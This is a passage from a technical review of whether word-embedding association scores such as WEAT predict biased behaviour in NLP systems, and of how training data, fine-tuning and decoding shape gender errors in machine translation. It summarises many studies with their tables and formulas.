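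They measured behaviour by gaps in precision and recall. Precision is the share of a system's positive answers that are correct, and recall is the share of real cases that it finds. Suppose a detector flags 80 tweets about women as hateful, is right about 60 of them, and misses 40 other hateful tweets about women. Its precision is 75% and its recall is 60%. If its recall for tweets about men is 70%, the recall gap is 10 percentage points. A detector with low precision censors harmless posts, and one with low recall lets abuse through. For coreference, the gap was between sentences that fit a stereotype and sentences that contradict it.

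The comparison covered hundreds of trained models. If WEAT scores reliably predicted the gap, the two would have a clear positive correlation for every combination of task and embedding.

| Task and type of bias | word2vec | fastText |
|---|---|---|
| English coreference, gender | Moderate positive correlation for precision and recall | No significant correlation |
| English hate speech, gender | No overall correlation | No overall correlation |
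| Spanish hate speech, gender | No positive correlation | Moderate negative correlation for precision |
| Spanish hate speech, migrants | Some negative correlations for precision | Positive correlation for recall, but only with dataset balancing |

The clearest positive result was for word2vec in coreference. For English hate speech, WEAT had no overall correlation with the recall gap, but it had a moderate positive correlation when the researchers used Attract-Repel and a moderate negative one when they used dataset balancing. This is more damaging to WEAT than the lack of an overall correlation, because the same change in WEAT could go with a larger or a smaller gap, depending on which method produced it.

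The embedding method also affected the English detector's gender gap in precision before anyone altered the vectors. With fastText, precision was 10 points higher for hate speech about men than for hate speech about women. With word2vec, it was 4 points lower for hate speech about men, although both embeddings were trained on the same tweets.

The Spanish results are weaker evidence. The researchers had fewer data points and found it harder to produce an even range of bias scores. Nearly all the nouns for both science and the arts in the translated WEAT lists were grammatically feminine, so they had to replace many of them with pairs such as "científico" and "científica" (scientific). Even without any alteration, the Spanish detector was better at identifying hate speech against women than other hate speech, so there was no gap of the usual kind to predict.

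Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues conclude that "WEAT should not be used to measure progress in debiasing algorithms", though they still consider it useful for describing bias in human texts. They acknowledge that they tested only classification tasks. Their systems chose among labels or matched pronouns with people but did not generate text, so the study contains no direct evidence about translation. They cite the finding by Vig and colleagues that gender effects in text generation are strongest in the embedding layer, and leave open whether generation would give a different result.

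### Matching the words

A weak correlation could also mean that the two measures captured different biases. The English WEAT lists covered careers, mathematics and science for every task. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues considered coreference as close a match to these lists as possible, since both involve careers. Their paper gives "programmer" and "engineer" as examples of the mathematics and science words, but the lists in its appendix include neither and instead have words such as "algebra" and "NASA". The match is poorer still for hate speech, since it is not obvious why an association between men and science should affect whether a system detects abuse.

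Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, repeated the English experiments with words taken from the test data. For coreference, they used the stereotypically male and female jobs in WinoBias, together with "he", "him", "she" and "her". For hate speech, they looked for words typical of hateful tweets by calculating

score of w = log₂ [ P(w in hateful tweets) / P(w in all tweets) ]

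They took the 40 highest-scoring words, leaving out rare ones, and selected the final list by hand. They used a similar method to find words typical of tweets about men and of tweets about women.

Katô and Miyao used dataset balancing and Attract-Repel at different strengths to produce 45 embeddings, more than twice as many data points as in the original study. They reported Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two measures put the embeddings in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. The table gives the correlations between WEAT and the gap in F1, a score that combines precision and recall. The last column covers the three standard gender lists.

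| Task | Embedding | Matched words | Standard WEAT lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coreference, harder sentences | word2vec | 0.83 | 0.06 to 0.10 |
| Coreference, harder sentences | fastText | 0.91 | −0.12 to −0.10 |
| Coreference, sentences with grammatical clues | word2vec | 0.91 | −0.14 to −0.09 |
| Coreference, sentences with grammatical clues | fastText | 0.89 | −0.20 to −0.17 |
| Hate speech about men and women | word2vec | 0.21 | −0.12 to −0.08 |
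| Hate speech about men and women | fastText | 0.01 | 0.00 to 0.03 |

WEAT ranked the embeddings in almost the same order as the coreference gap did when it used matched words. With the standard word lists, the correlation disappeared, even for word2vec, where the original study had found a moderate one.

However, the matched experiments differ from the others in more than the words used in the score. Katô and Miyao also made the embeddings more or less biased using the matched words and their near neighbours in the matched experiments, and the WEAT lists and their neighbours in the others. Altering the embeddings with the matched words moves the WinoBias jobs directly towards or away from "he" and "she". Altering them with the WEAT lists may have hardly moved those jobs, in which case there was little change in behaviour for the score to predict.

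The strong correlations also come from embeddings that the researchers altered on purpose. A wide range of bias makes a correlation easier to detect, and ordinary embeddings probably differ much less, so WEAT might not rank them as well. But because the researchers created the differences between the vectors, the result is better evidence that associations with pronouns affect coreference than a correlation among ordinary embeddings would be.

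Even when WEAT ranks embeddings well, embeddings that score 0 can still produce a biased system. In coreference, such embeddings still had an F1 gap of about 0.1, or 10 percentage points. The system could have learned the remaining bias from its own training text, or from features of the vectors that WEAT does not measure. Katô and Miyao warn that relying on WEAT alone might lead people to underestimate a system's bias.

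They also tried another intrinsic measure, relative negative sentiment bias (RNSB). This trains a simple classifier to distinguish the vectors for "he" and "him" from those for "she" and "her", and then applies it to the two lists of jobs. If f₁ and f₂ are the average probabilities of "female" for the male-typed and female-typed jobs, the score is

RNSB = (f₂ − f₁) / (f₁ + f₂)

With matched words, RNSB's correlations with the coreference gaps were between 0.56 and 0.67. Embeddings with nearly the same RNSB score often had very different gaps, so the score was of little use for predicting a particular system's gap.

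For hate speech, the F1 gap may hide a small effect. If an embedding associates men with hateful words, a detector should flag more tweets about men. Its recall for those tweets would rise and its precision would fall, leaving F1 much the same. Katô and Miyao tested gender and race with both embedding methods, and in all four cases the correlations for precision and recall had the expected signs when the words matched. But the largest was only 0.33, and precision and recall depend on each other, so this is slight evidence of a weak relationship.

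Katô and Miyao suggest that the tasks differ. A coreference system decides which job goes with a pronoun, which is close to the comparison that WEAT makes. A hate-speech detector judges a whole tweet, which can contain a hateful word without being hate speech. By this reasoning, translation should be more like coreference, since a system translating "O bir hemşire" into English also has to match a job with a pronoun. But translation is also subject to the masculine default, which WEAT largely misses.

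### Contextual models

In contextual models, the choice of test sentences can matter as much as the choice of words. Orgad and Belinkov demonstrated this in *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) with RoBERTa, a language model they trained to predict people's occupations from short biographies. They compared models trained on the original biographies, two balanced versions, and a version without explicit gender words such as "he" and "she".

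The intrinsic measure was compression, which indicates how easily a classifier can extract gender from a model's internal representations. Compression accounted for 57% of the variation in one extrinsic bias score when measured on the biographies (r² = 0.567), but only 2.5% when measured on WinoBias sentences (r² = 0.025). The correlations with the other extrinsic scores also disappeared. Both comparisons used the same trained models and predictions, and only the sentences used for the intrinsic score changed.

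This result does not directly test WEAT, because compression is not an association score. But it shows that a lack of correlation can come from measuring a model's internal representations on unsuitable text. A high correlation is also less useful in practice, because a developer would need text from the intended task to get it, and could often use that text to test the system directly.

The extrinsic measures were no more stable. For each occupation, Orgad and Belinkov compared the precision gap between women and men with the share of women in the training data. The correlation was 0.71 on the original test set, but −0.89 with the same model on a test set with equal numbers of women and men in every occupation. If changing the test set can reverse the result of an extrinsic measure, a poor correlation with that measure does not necessarily mean the intrinsic score is flawed.

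*On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations* (Cao, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2022) compared 19 language models, including versions of BERT and GPT-2. It included text generation, which Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues had not. The two intrinsic measures were the Contextualized Embedding Association Test (CEAT), which extends WEAT, and the change in word probabilities that Kurita and colleagues had introduced. For each measure, the researchers calculated how much the scores varied between social groups, then checked whether models with large differences on one measure also had large differences on another.

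These are the correlations for gender:

| Behaviour | CEAT | Word probabilities | CEAT with toxicity words |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms in toxicity detection | −0.12 | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| False alarms in hate-speech detection | −0.12 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| Toxicity of generated text | 0.21 | −0.28 | 0.91 |
| Sentiment of generated text | −0.03 | 0.54 | −0.46 |

The original CEAT used pleasant and unpleasant words. When Cao and colleagues replaced them with 20 toxic and 20 non-toxic words from a toxicity dataset, its correlation with the toxicity of generated text rose from 0.21 to 0.91. This supports Katô and Miyao's point about matching and suggests that an association score can sometimes predict generated text.

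This result is fragile, however. Only 12 of the 19 models were suitable for generating text, and with so few, one or two unusual models can produce a high correlation. The same change of words did not affect the corresponding correlation for race, which stayed at 0.41. The measure of variation also ignores direction, so a model that treats women worse can get the same score as one that treats men worse. Katô and Miyao note that none of the models had been debiased, and the models differed in size and design as well as in bias.

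Cao and colleagues also measured how often each model assigned a higher probability to a stereotyped sentence than to one that contradicts the stereotype, and compared this with the stereotypes in the text the model generated. The correlation for gender was −0.32, and none of the correlations for gender, race or religion was statistically significant.

The method of picking words can change a model's output even when its internal representations stay the same. Cao and colleagues raised GPT-2's temperature from 0.5 to 1.0, which makes its choice of words more random. The share of generated sentences with negative sentiment rose from 4.6% to 15.6%. An intrinsic score is computed from the representations, so it cannot reflect this difference. It also cannot reflect the effect of the method a translation system uses to pick tokens, such as beam search.

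Intrinsic measures are also inconsistent with one another. *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (2021) compared several of them on contextual models and found that different sentence templates and different ways of extracting the embeddings gave incompatible results. The available measures did not correlate with unfair decisions in later tasks, with one possible exception. The paper recommends also testing for unfairness in the tasks themselves.

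### Word associations that language models produce

Outsiders cannot access the internal vectors of many commercial language models, so Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, asked models for associations directly. They typically gave a model two names, such as Julia and Ben, and a list of words such as "wedding" and "office", and asked it to write one of the names after each word.

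The score adds two shares. For gender and science, it is

score = (arts words among those given to girls) / (all words given to girls) + (science words among those given to boys) / (all words given to boys) − 1

The score is 0 when there is no association and 1 when the model follows the stereotype for every word. In one example, GPT-4 paired "girl" with seven school subjects, five of them in the arts or humanities, and "boy" with seven, five of them sciences. The score for this example is 5/7 + 5/7 − 1, or 0.43.

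Bai and colleagues tested eight models on 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health, and found significant associations for 19. They also asked the models to make decisions related to these associations. For example, a model wrote short profiles of Julia and Ben, a married couple, and then had to suggest who should lead a workshop on weddings and who should lead one on management. GPT-4 tended to assign the wedding workshop to Julia and the management workshop to Ben. Decisions across the models were also significantly biased for 19 of the 21 stereotypes, although less strongly than the associations.

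This shows that associations and biased decisions can occur in the same models. The evidence that associations predict decisions comes from an analysis of GPT-4 in a preprint of the study, *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (2024). An increase of 1 in the association score multiplied the odds of a biased decision by about 2.68. If a biased decision were 50% likely at a score of 0, it would be about 73% likely at a score of 1. In the same analysis, a score based on embeddings predicted the decisions less well.

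The comparison is somewhat unfair to embeddings because the vectors came from text-embedding-3-small, a separate OpenAI model, and not from GPT-4. The association task and the decision were in a single prompt, so writing "Julia" next to "wedding" might have made GPT-4 more likely to give Julia the wedding workshop. The researchers combined the tasks to pair each association with a decision, much as psychologists pair two results from the same person. The result therefore shows a relationship within one conversation, and a developer who ran the association test separately might find a weaker one.

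The relationship was less clear across models. Larger models tended to have stronger associations, but the bias in their decisions was unrelated to their size. *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models* applied the same kind of test to medical topics in 2026 and also found stronger associations in larger models. The average was 0.47 for DeepSeek-Chat and 0.22 for the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B.

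GPT-4 was also less biased when it judged one person at a time than when it divided two roles between two people. For example, when asked whether female students should study science, it answered yes 91% of the time. Translation into Spanish or Italian is more like dividing the roles, because the system often has to choose between a masculine and a feminine form.

### Associations without biased decisions

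*Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, August 2026) tested more models and measured associations and decisions separately. It examined social class in Chile, where some surnames are linked to the elite. The study used ten elite surnames and ten common ones, plus ten rare ones to check whether models were responding to status or only to an unusual name.

In the association test, each model divided 100 points between possible backgrounds, such as more and less prestigious universities, based only on a surname. In the decision test, it scored 192 invented applicants for university places, jobs, research fellowships and legal aid. Each applicant appeared with an elite surname, with a common surname and with no name, while the evidence about them stayed the same.

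The table shows how much higher the elite surnames scored than the common ones. The association is in points out of 100, and the decision effect is in standard deviations.

| Model | Association with high status | Effect on decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | +62.1 | 0.000 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +53.6 | +0.002 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | +41.8 | −0.002 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | +40.8 | −0.049 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | +36.9 | +0.031 |
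| DeepSeek V3.2 | +10.0 | −0.021 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | +7.0 | +0.095 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | +6.0 | −0.034 |

Gemini 3.6 Flash had the strongest association but showed essentially no difference in its decisions. Llama 4 Maverick had one of the weakest associations and the largest effect in favour of elite names, though that effect was small. Across the eight models, the correlation between the association and the effect on decisions was 0.20 (p = 0.63). Across 80 combinations of model and surname pair, the correlation was 0.07 (p = 0.57).

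The first correlation is very imprecise because it is based on only eight models. It also uses the raw decision scores, which vary much more in some models than in others. The correlation is about −0.19 when calculated from the standardized effects in the table, so even its sign depends on the scale. For five of the models, the difference was demonstrably smaller than 0.1 standard deviations, which left little for the association to predict. The study is therefore better evidence that a strong association can exist without biased decisions than that associations and decisions are generally unrelated.

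Differences between the tasks may partly explain why the results differ from those for GPT-4. The Chilean applicants came with relevant evidence and usually explicit rules for weighing it, so a model had better information than the surname. For Julia and Ben, the model had only short profiles it had written itself. A translation system also has little evidence when it translates "O bir doktor", but it has more when a sentence contains a gender cue. An association might therefore matter more in sentences without a cue. This is only an analogy, since the study covers surnames and class, not translation.

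### Comparing fastText with Google Translate

Direct evidence about translation is scarce. Mohammadi, Tamborini and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Gender Stereotypes and Biases in Automated Translation from English to Italian*, compared associations in fastText with the output of Google Translate. They took 333 English words, including occupations, adjectives and sports, from the analogies that Bolukbasi and colleagues published. They measured whether each word's vector was closer to "she" or "he", and translated the words one at a time.

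In the English embedding, 231 of the words were closer to "she" and 102 to "he". But of the 157 words without a gender in English, Google Translate made 91 masculine and 32 feminine, and the other 34 had a form that could be either. If the translations had followed the embedding's associations, most of these words should have become feminine.

Some individual words also contradict the embedding:

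| English word | Similarity to "she" | Similarity to "he" | Difference | Google's translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nurse | 0.556 | 0.241 | +0.315 | infermiera (feminine) |
| architect | 0.211 | 0.065 | +0.146 | architetto (masculine) |
| surgeon | 0.049 | −0.023 | +0.072 | chirurgo (masculine) |
| doctor | 0.119 | 0.137 | −0.018 | medico (masculine) |
| politician | 0.301 | 0.413 | −0.112 | politico (masculine) |

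"Architect" and "surgeon" are closer to "she", but their translations are masculine, so the sign of the difference is a poor guide to a translation's gender. Ranking words by the difference could still be informative. Of these five words, only the one with the largest difference has a feminine translation, as one would expect if a job needed a strong association with women to overcome the masculine default. Five words are too few to establish this, and Mohammadi and colleagues did not calculate a correlation for the full list.

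The general lean towards "she" may not mean much either. The list includes 89 words that are feminine by definition, such as "aunt". Even if all of them were closer to "she", at least 142 of the other 244 words were too, including some that are masculine by definition or have no gender. As with the Turkish embeddings that Altinok tested, measuring gender with a single pair of words can shift the scores of a whole vocabulary towards one gender.

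Mohammadi and colleagues then measured how close the Italian translations were to "lei" (she) and "lui" (he), and found the balance had shifted towards "lui". The shift partly reflects the grammatical gender Google had already chosen, since "architetto" is closer to "lui" while its feminine form, "architetta", is closer to "lei".

Their results do not support their conclusion that most of the bias in machine translation comes from the word embeddings used in training. FastText and Google Translate are separate systems, and nothing in the study shows that Google uses fastText vectors. The embedding generally leans towards women, while the translations lean towards men. The words also had no context, so a masculine default explains the translations more easily than the associations do.

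### The missing comparison

No published study appears to have correlated WEAT scores with translation errors across many systems. Gupta, Ramesh and Singh (2021) come close in *Evaluating Gender Bias in Hindi-English Machine Translation*. They computed bias measures for pre-trained embeddings and for the embeddings their own translation system had learned, and they evaluated the translations with a version of the index that Cho and colleagues had used for Korean. Using the system's own vectors avoids the main weakness of the fastText comparison. But they studied only one translation system, so their results can't show whether systems with higher association scores make more errors.

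Studies of translation output have covered many systems but have not measured their embeddings. *Gender Coreference and Bias Evaluation at WMT 2020* (2020) ran WinoMT on the systems entered in an annual translation competition and compared their gender errors with BLEU, a measure of translation quality. Systems with lower BLEU scores made more errors for women than for men, while those with higher scores made more of their errors on people whose jobs contradict gender stereotypes. This complicates any attempt to link errors to embeddings. If better systems also had different WEAT scores, those scores could correlate with the type of error simply because both depend on quality.

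To test the link properly, researchers would need access to the embedding tables of many translation systems of similar quality. The results with WinoBias suggest that they should compute WEAT with the occupations from the translation test rather than words such as "salary" or "algebra". They would also need to count stereotype errors separately from masculine defaults.

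## Does changing the training text change the translations?

The training corpus can also explain gender errors, without static embeddings. A translation system learns from its corpus how probable each word is in a given sentence, and usually outputs the most probable one. If the corpus is the source of the errors, changing it should change the translations.

### How a majority becomes a rule

Suppose the training corpus has 100 sentences about a nurse whose gender the source doesn't state. They are alike in every way the system can detect, and 70 of the translations use "she". If the system gives "she" a probability p and "he" the rest, training tries to minimize

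average error = −0.7 × log p − 0.3 × log(1 − p)

The error is 0.69 when p is 0.5, 0.61 when p is 0.7 and 0.76 when p is 0.9. It is lowest when p is exactly 0.7, so training by itself doesn't exaggerate the majority.

The exaggeration comes from how the system picks its output. Saunders and Byrne (2020), in *Reducing Gender Bias in Neural Machine Translation as a Domain Adaptation Problem*, write the usual rule as

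translation = the sentence y with the highest p(y | source sentence)

Because 0.7 is more than 0.3, the system writes "she" for all 100 nurses. This is a sensible rule for translating one sentence at a time, because always choosing "she" matches the training translations 70% of the time, while picking at random in proportion to the probabilities would match 58% (0.7² + 0.3²).

The table applies the rule to five occupations with invented shares.

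| Occupation | "She" in the training text | "She" in the output |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 70% | 100% |
| Pharmacist | 48% | 0% |
| Accountant | 45% | 0% |
| Doctor | 35% | 0% |
| Mechanic | 2% | 0% |
| Average | 40% | 20% |

The pharmacist becomes a man in every translation, although the training text hardly associates pharmacists with either gender. A general surplus of masculine words is enough to push most occupations below 50% feminine, which produces a masculine default. The few occupations that stay above 50% come out feminine every time, which looks like a stereotype. Under the same rule, the cook in the earlier invented corpus would become a man.

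This accounts for sentences without a gender cue. But when the source contains "she", nearly all comparable training translations should be feminine, so the most probable form should be the correct one. If the system still gets the gender wrong, its probabilities are wrong, perhaps because the training text had too few feminine forms for it to learn when to use them.

### How often masculine and feminine words occur

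Schiebinger (2014) gave an early version of the frequency explanation in *Nature*, writing that Google Translate defaulted to "he" because "he" was more common on the web than "she". She also cited an analysis of American books showing that the ratio of masculine to feminine pronouns had fallen from 4:1 in the 1960s to about 2:1. In Mètode's *Interview with Londa Schiebinger*, she objected that the translations did not reflect this change.

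Under the rule above, the translations would not change. If "he" outnumbers "she" by 4:1, its probability is 80%, and at 2:1 it is 67%. Without other information, a system that picks the more probable pronoun writes "he" every time in both cases. The interview gives a ratio of 4:1 for "he said" on the web, while Gendered Innovations, Schiebinger's project at Stanford, gives 2:1, but the predicted translation is the same for either figure.

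Counting pronouns across a whole corpus is a poor way to predict translations. Saunders and Byrne trained an English-Spanish system on United Nations documents, in which English sentences with masculine words outnumbered those with feminine words by only 1.1 to 1. But on WinoMT, the system produced more than six masculine translations for every feminine one. Much of the apparent balance in the documents came from phrases such as "empower women" and "violence against women", which don't show women in particular jobs.

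Counts of job titles are more informative. *The practical ethics of bias reduction in machine translation* (Tomalin, Byrne and colleagues, 2021) reports them for a 5% sample of an English-German training corpus of 17.2 million sentence pairs.

| Occupation | Masculine German forms | Feminine German forms | Feminine share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 7 | 64 | 90% |
| Teacher | 1,125 | 147 | 12% |
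| Politician | 544 | 27 | 5% |
| Seller | 436 | 19 | 4% |
| Doctor | 853 | 35 | 4% |
| Engineer | 451 | 6 | 1% |

Women made up 45.5% of doctors in Germany in 2014, but the masculine "Arzt" is about 24 times as common in the sample as the feminine "Ärztin". (The article's text gives the ratio as 38, which does not match its own counts.) The masculine form also dominates for teachers, even though teaching is stereotypically a woman's job. Many of the 1,125 occurrences of "Lehrer" do not refer to men, because German speakers conventionally use the word for mixed groups and for teachers in general. A system trained on such text could learn to make teachers masculine without learning any stereotype about them.

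The age of the text can add to the imbalance. Ondoño-Soler and Forcada point out in *The Exacerbation of (Grammatical) Gender Stereotypes in English–Spanish Machine Translation* (2022) that older texts show women as housewives or unpaid carers more often, and as workers less often, than recent texts do.

### Rare forms and split words

Rare words are also more likely to consist of several tokens, which might make them harder to produce. Eluz, Limisiewicz and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the Impact of Training Data Distribution and Subword Tokenization*, tried to separate the effect of this splitting from the effect of rarity. (Eluz also led the later experiment on OPUS-MT's embedding tables, under the spelling Iluz.)

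Native speakers translated 40 occupations into German, Spanish and Hebrew, giving 45 to 67 pairs of masculine and feminine forms per language. The researchers counted these forms in about a million sentences sampled from OPUS-MT's training data. In German, the masculine forms were almost ten times as common as the feminine forms, although women make up most of the workers in half of the occupations.

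Feminine forms generally had more tokens than masculine ones, and forms that contradicted the stereotype had more than forms that matched it. The more extra tokens the counter-stereotypical form had, the worse OPUS-MT did on it compared with the stereotypical form. The correlations were −0.37 in German and Spanish and −0.41 in Hebrew, all statistically significant. Comparing masculine with feminine forms instead gave weaker correlations that were not significant.

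Word frequency seems to explain most of this. More common forms had fewer tokens and more accurate translations in all three languages. After controlling for frequency, Eluz and colleagues found no significant relationship between the number of tokens and accuracy (p = 0.78 in German, 0.62 in Spanish and 0.39 in Hebrew). With so few word pairs, the test could have missed a small effect. However, they also cite a study in which systems that work with single characters had similar levels of gender bias to systems that use larger tokens.

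Eluz and colleagues then fine-tuned OPUS-MT, which means they continued training the finished system on a smaller, selected set of examples. These were sentences of the form "He is the doctor" and "She is the doctor", with equal numbers of each. The table gives the WinoMT results before and after fine-tuning, from *Exploring the Impact of Training Data Distribution and Subword Tokenization*.

| Measure | German | Spanish | Hebrew |
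|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 62.2% → 67.1% | 56.3% → 58.9% | 52.1% → 54.0% |
| Masculine–feminine gap | 9.6 → −2.9 | 16.4 → 10.9 | 12.3 → 7.8 |
| Stereotype gap | 12.5 → 21.5 | 16.7 → 20.0 | 40.4 → 35.1 |
| BLEU | 31.4 → 31.3 | 42.8 → 42.0 | 36.0 → 35.8 |

The balanced sentences weakened the masculine default but widened the stereotype gap in German and Spanish. A system that uses masculine forms for almost everybody does about equally badly on stereotypically male and stereotypically female occupations, so the gap is small. If it starts using feminine forms mainly for nurses and receptionists, the gap widens.

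Eluz and colleagues also tried adding the job titles to the vocabulary as whole tokens before fine-tuning. Compared with fine-tuning alone, this brought little improvement and lowered BLEU by 2.2 points in German and 3.7 in Spanish. The comparison is somewhat unfair to whole tokens, since the system had only the short fine-tuning text to learn their vectors from.

The experiment also makes it harder to separate the effects of embeddings from those of training text. The researchers updated only the embedding tables and left the rest of the system unchanged. The new text therefore had its effect through the embeddings, although the researchers had not tried to remove a gender direction from them.

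### Balancing the number of men and women

Template sentences are artificial, so Costa-jussà and de Jorge used real ones in *Fine-tuning Neural Machine Translation on Gender-Balanced Datasets* (2020). They collected about 27,000 sentence pairs from Wikipedia biographies of women and 47,000 from biographies of men, then removed pairs from the men's set until the two sets were the same size. They used the remaining 54,000 pairs to fine-tune an English-Spanish system they had trained on two million sentence pairs from the European Parliament.

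Fine-tuning can cause catastrophic forgetting, in which a system gets better at the new examples and worse at everything else. To limit this, the researchers mixed some or all of the parliamentary text back in.

| Training | BLEU | WinoMT, all | Pro-stereotypical | Anti-stereotypical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parliament only | 26.87 | 46.6% | 53.5% | 44.3% |
| Parliament and biographies from the start | 28.37 | 47.3% | 56.2% | 39.0% |
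| Parliament, then biographies | 27.51 | 48.3% | 59.3% | 43.1% |
| Parliament, then biographies with 40% of Parliament | 28.61 | 49.0% | 59.0% | 45.0% |
| Parliament, then biographies with all of Parliament | 28.68 | 49.8% | 66.3% | 44.5% |

Translation quality improved, and Costa-jussà and de Jorge conclude that their method can reduce gender bias significantly. But nearly all of the gain is in sentences that fit the stereotype. The last system in the table gained 12.8 percentage points over the original system on these sentences and only 0.2 on those that contradict the stereotype, so the gap between the two more than doubled.

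A system that picks the most probable form could produce this pattern. If nurses are women in 40% of the sentences about them and engineers are women in 10%, randomly cutting the sentences about men from 47,000 to 27,000 would raise these shares to about 54% and 16%. The system would switch to the feminine form for nurses, whose share now exceeds 50%, but keep the masculine form for engineers. Balancing the total numbers of men and women does not balance them within each occupation, and Costa-jussà and de Jorge name balancing each occupation as the next step.

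The table also shows that the order of training matters. The second and last systems learned from the same text, but the one that had the biographies added later did better on both kinds of sentence. That system also trained on the parliamentary text in two rounds, so the extra training may have helped too.

### Adapting a system with 388 sentences

Saunders and Byrne wrote a pair of sentences for each of 194 occupations, such as "The engineer finished his work" and "The engineer finished her work", and translated all 388 into German, Spanish and Hebrew. They treated text without gender bias as a new domain, as a developer might treat medical or legal documents when adapting a general system.

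The table gives WinoMT accuracy, with BLEU on ordinary text in brackets.

| System | German | Spanish | Hebrew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60.1% (42.7) | 49.6% (27.8) | 51.3% (23.8) |
| Fine-tuned briefly | 78.3% (40.8) | 68.6% (26.7) | 65.7% (22.9) |
| Fine-tuned for longer | 85.3% (36.5) | 72.4% (25.3) | 72.6% (22.5) |
| Fine-tuned with a penalty | 74.2% (42.2) | 67.8% (27.2) | 65.2% (23.3) |
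| Original translation, with genders rechosen | 81.7% (42.5) | 68.4% (27.7) | 63.8% (23.6) |

Brief fine-tuning raised accuracy by 14 to 19 percentage points but lowered general translation quality. Training for longer raised accuracy further and reduced BLEU in German by more than six points.

The researchers tried two ways to limit the damage. One, elastic weight consolidation, adds a penalty to the error that training minimizes:

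new error = error on the 388 sentences + λ × sum of F_j × (new value of j − old value of j)²

Here j indexes the numbers in the network, F_j estimates how much the original translations depend on number j, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty lets the system change unimportant numbers freely while keeping important ones close to their old values. This limited the loss to about 0.5 BLEU points and kept most of the gain in accuracy.

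The other method keeps the original system's translation and reconsiders only the genders. A program lists versions of the translation with different gender forms, such as "der Arzt" and "die Ärztin", and the fine-tuned system chooses the most probable version. The last row of the table uses the fine-tuned system that had lost the most general quality. Because it could only choose between gender forms, BLEU fell by at most 0.2 points.

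This also works on translations from systems that outsiders cannot retrain. It raised Google's accuracy in Spanish from 53.1% to 68.9% when applied to the commercial translations that Stanovsky and colleagues had collected in 2019. In German, the four commercial systems had scored between 48.6% and 74.1%, and afterwards they all scored between 78.4% and 82.0%.

Some of the improvement comes from learning job titles that also appear in WinoMT. When Saunders and Byrne replaced the sentences containing those titles with ones such as "The tall woman finished her work", German accuracy reached 71.2% instead of 78.3%. That is still 11 points above the original system's accuracy, so the system had learned something more general than those specific titles.

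Each of the 388 sentences mentions only one person, so the system might have learned to give everyone in a sentence the pronoun's gender without working out whom the pronoun refers to. Neither WinoMT accuracy nor minimal pair accuracy would reveal this, because they don't measure the gender given to the other person in a test sentence.

The size of the effect is hard to explain by frequency alone. The German system had already learned from 17.5 million sentence pairs, and adding 388 more hardly changes the overall counts of masculine and feminine forms. The original system must already have been able to produce many of the feminine forms, and training on the 388 pairs at the end made it more likely to use them. The instruction tuning that improved TowerInstruct's use of pronouns was also continued training on selected text, though with far more of it.

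Forgetting is a general problem with this approach. According to *Domain Adaptation and Multi-Domain Adaptation for Neural Machine Translation* (2021), methods that adapt a system to improve its handling of gender usually include some protection against forgetting.

### Why balancing the whole corpus did worse

Fine-tuning does not change the original training text. European Union guidelines from 2019 recommended removing bias from data before training, and Tomalin and colleagues tested whether this would work for translation. They estimated that one person spending five seconds on each of 34.5 million sentences would need five and a half years without a break. They therefore tried three automatic methods on the English-German corpus.

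Researchers made three versions of the training corpus and trained a new translation system on each. The first kept only sentence pairs with equal numbers of masculine and feminine words on the English side. The second repeated some sentences until the total numbers of masculine and feminine words were equal. For the third, the researchers swapped the genders in English sentences and had the original system translate the results.

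| System | Sentence pairs | BLEU | WinoMT accuracy | Masculine translations per feminine one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original corpus | 17.2 million | 42.7 | 60.1% | 3.4 |
| Unbalanced sentences removed | 15.5 million | 38.2 | 47.9% | 7.1 |
| Sentences repeated | 18.1 million | 40.4 | 62.0% | 3.0 |
| Gender-swapped sentences added | 18.6 million | 41.1 | 59.1% | 3.4 |
| Original corpus, then 388 sentences with a penalty | 17.2 million + 388 | 42.2 | 74.2% | 1.6 |

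Tomalin and colleagues conclude that adapting a finished system is better than removing bias from its data. The last row and the earlier result come from the same experiment by Saunders and Byrne, who both co-wrote the article, so the row does not independently confirm that result.

The three methods failed. The removal method would delete both "She is a doctor" and "He is a doctor", because each has a word of one gender and none of the other. It would keep sentences with no gendered English words, even when the German translation is masculine, as when "engineers say" becomes "Ingenieure sagen". The resulting corpus looked balanced in English, but it had lost many of the examples from which a system could learn to write "Ärztin" for a woman.

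Repeating sentences added feminine examples but also repeated the stereotypes in them, and the stereotype gap grew from 13.4 to 17.5. Gender-swapping relied on the original system to translate the new sentences. If that system translated "doctor" in "She is a doctor" as the masculine "Arzt", the new corpus would contain another example of the error it was meant to correct.

The results are therefore evidence against these three methods more than against balanced data in general. Accurate German translations of all the swapped sentences might have worked much better, but millions of them would be difficult to produce. Fine-tuning on the swapped sentences instead of training from scratch didn't solve the problem. Saunders and Byrne found that it raised accuracy by three to four points in German and Spanish but lowered it by three in Hebrew.

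### Different systems trained on the same text

If the training text alone determined the errors, systems trained on the same text would make the same errors. In *Gender Bias Amplification During Speed-Quality Optimization in Neural Machine Translation*, Renduchintala, Diaz and colleagues (2021) kept the text the same and changed the system to make it faster. Their test sentences all contain a clear gender cue, as in "That physician is a funny lady!" or "My sister is a physician."

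The table shows how often the occupation had the correct gender, averaged over three training runs. "Fits" and "contradicts" refer to the stereotype.

| System | Spanish BLEU | Spanish, fits | Spanish, contradicts | German BLEU | German, fits | German, contradicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 33.2 | 80.9% | 44.2% | 27.2 | 67.7% | 39.7% |
| Greedy search | 32.7 | 79.5% | 44.9% | 26.7 | 65.0% | 39.2% |
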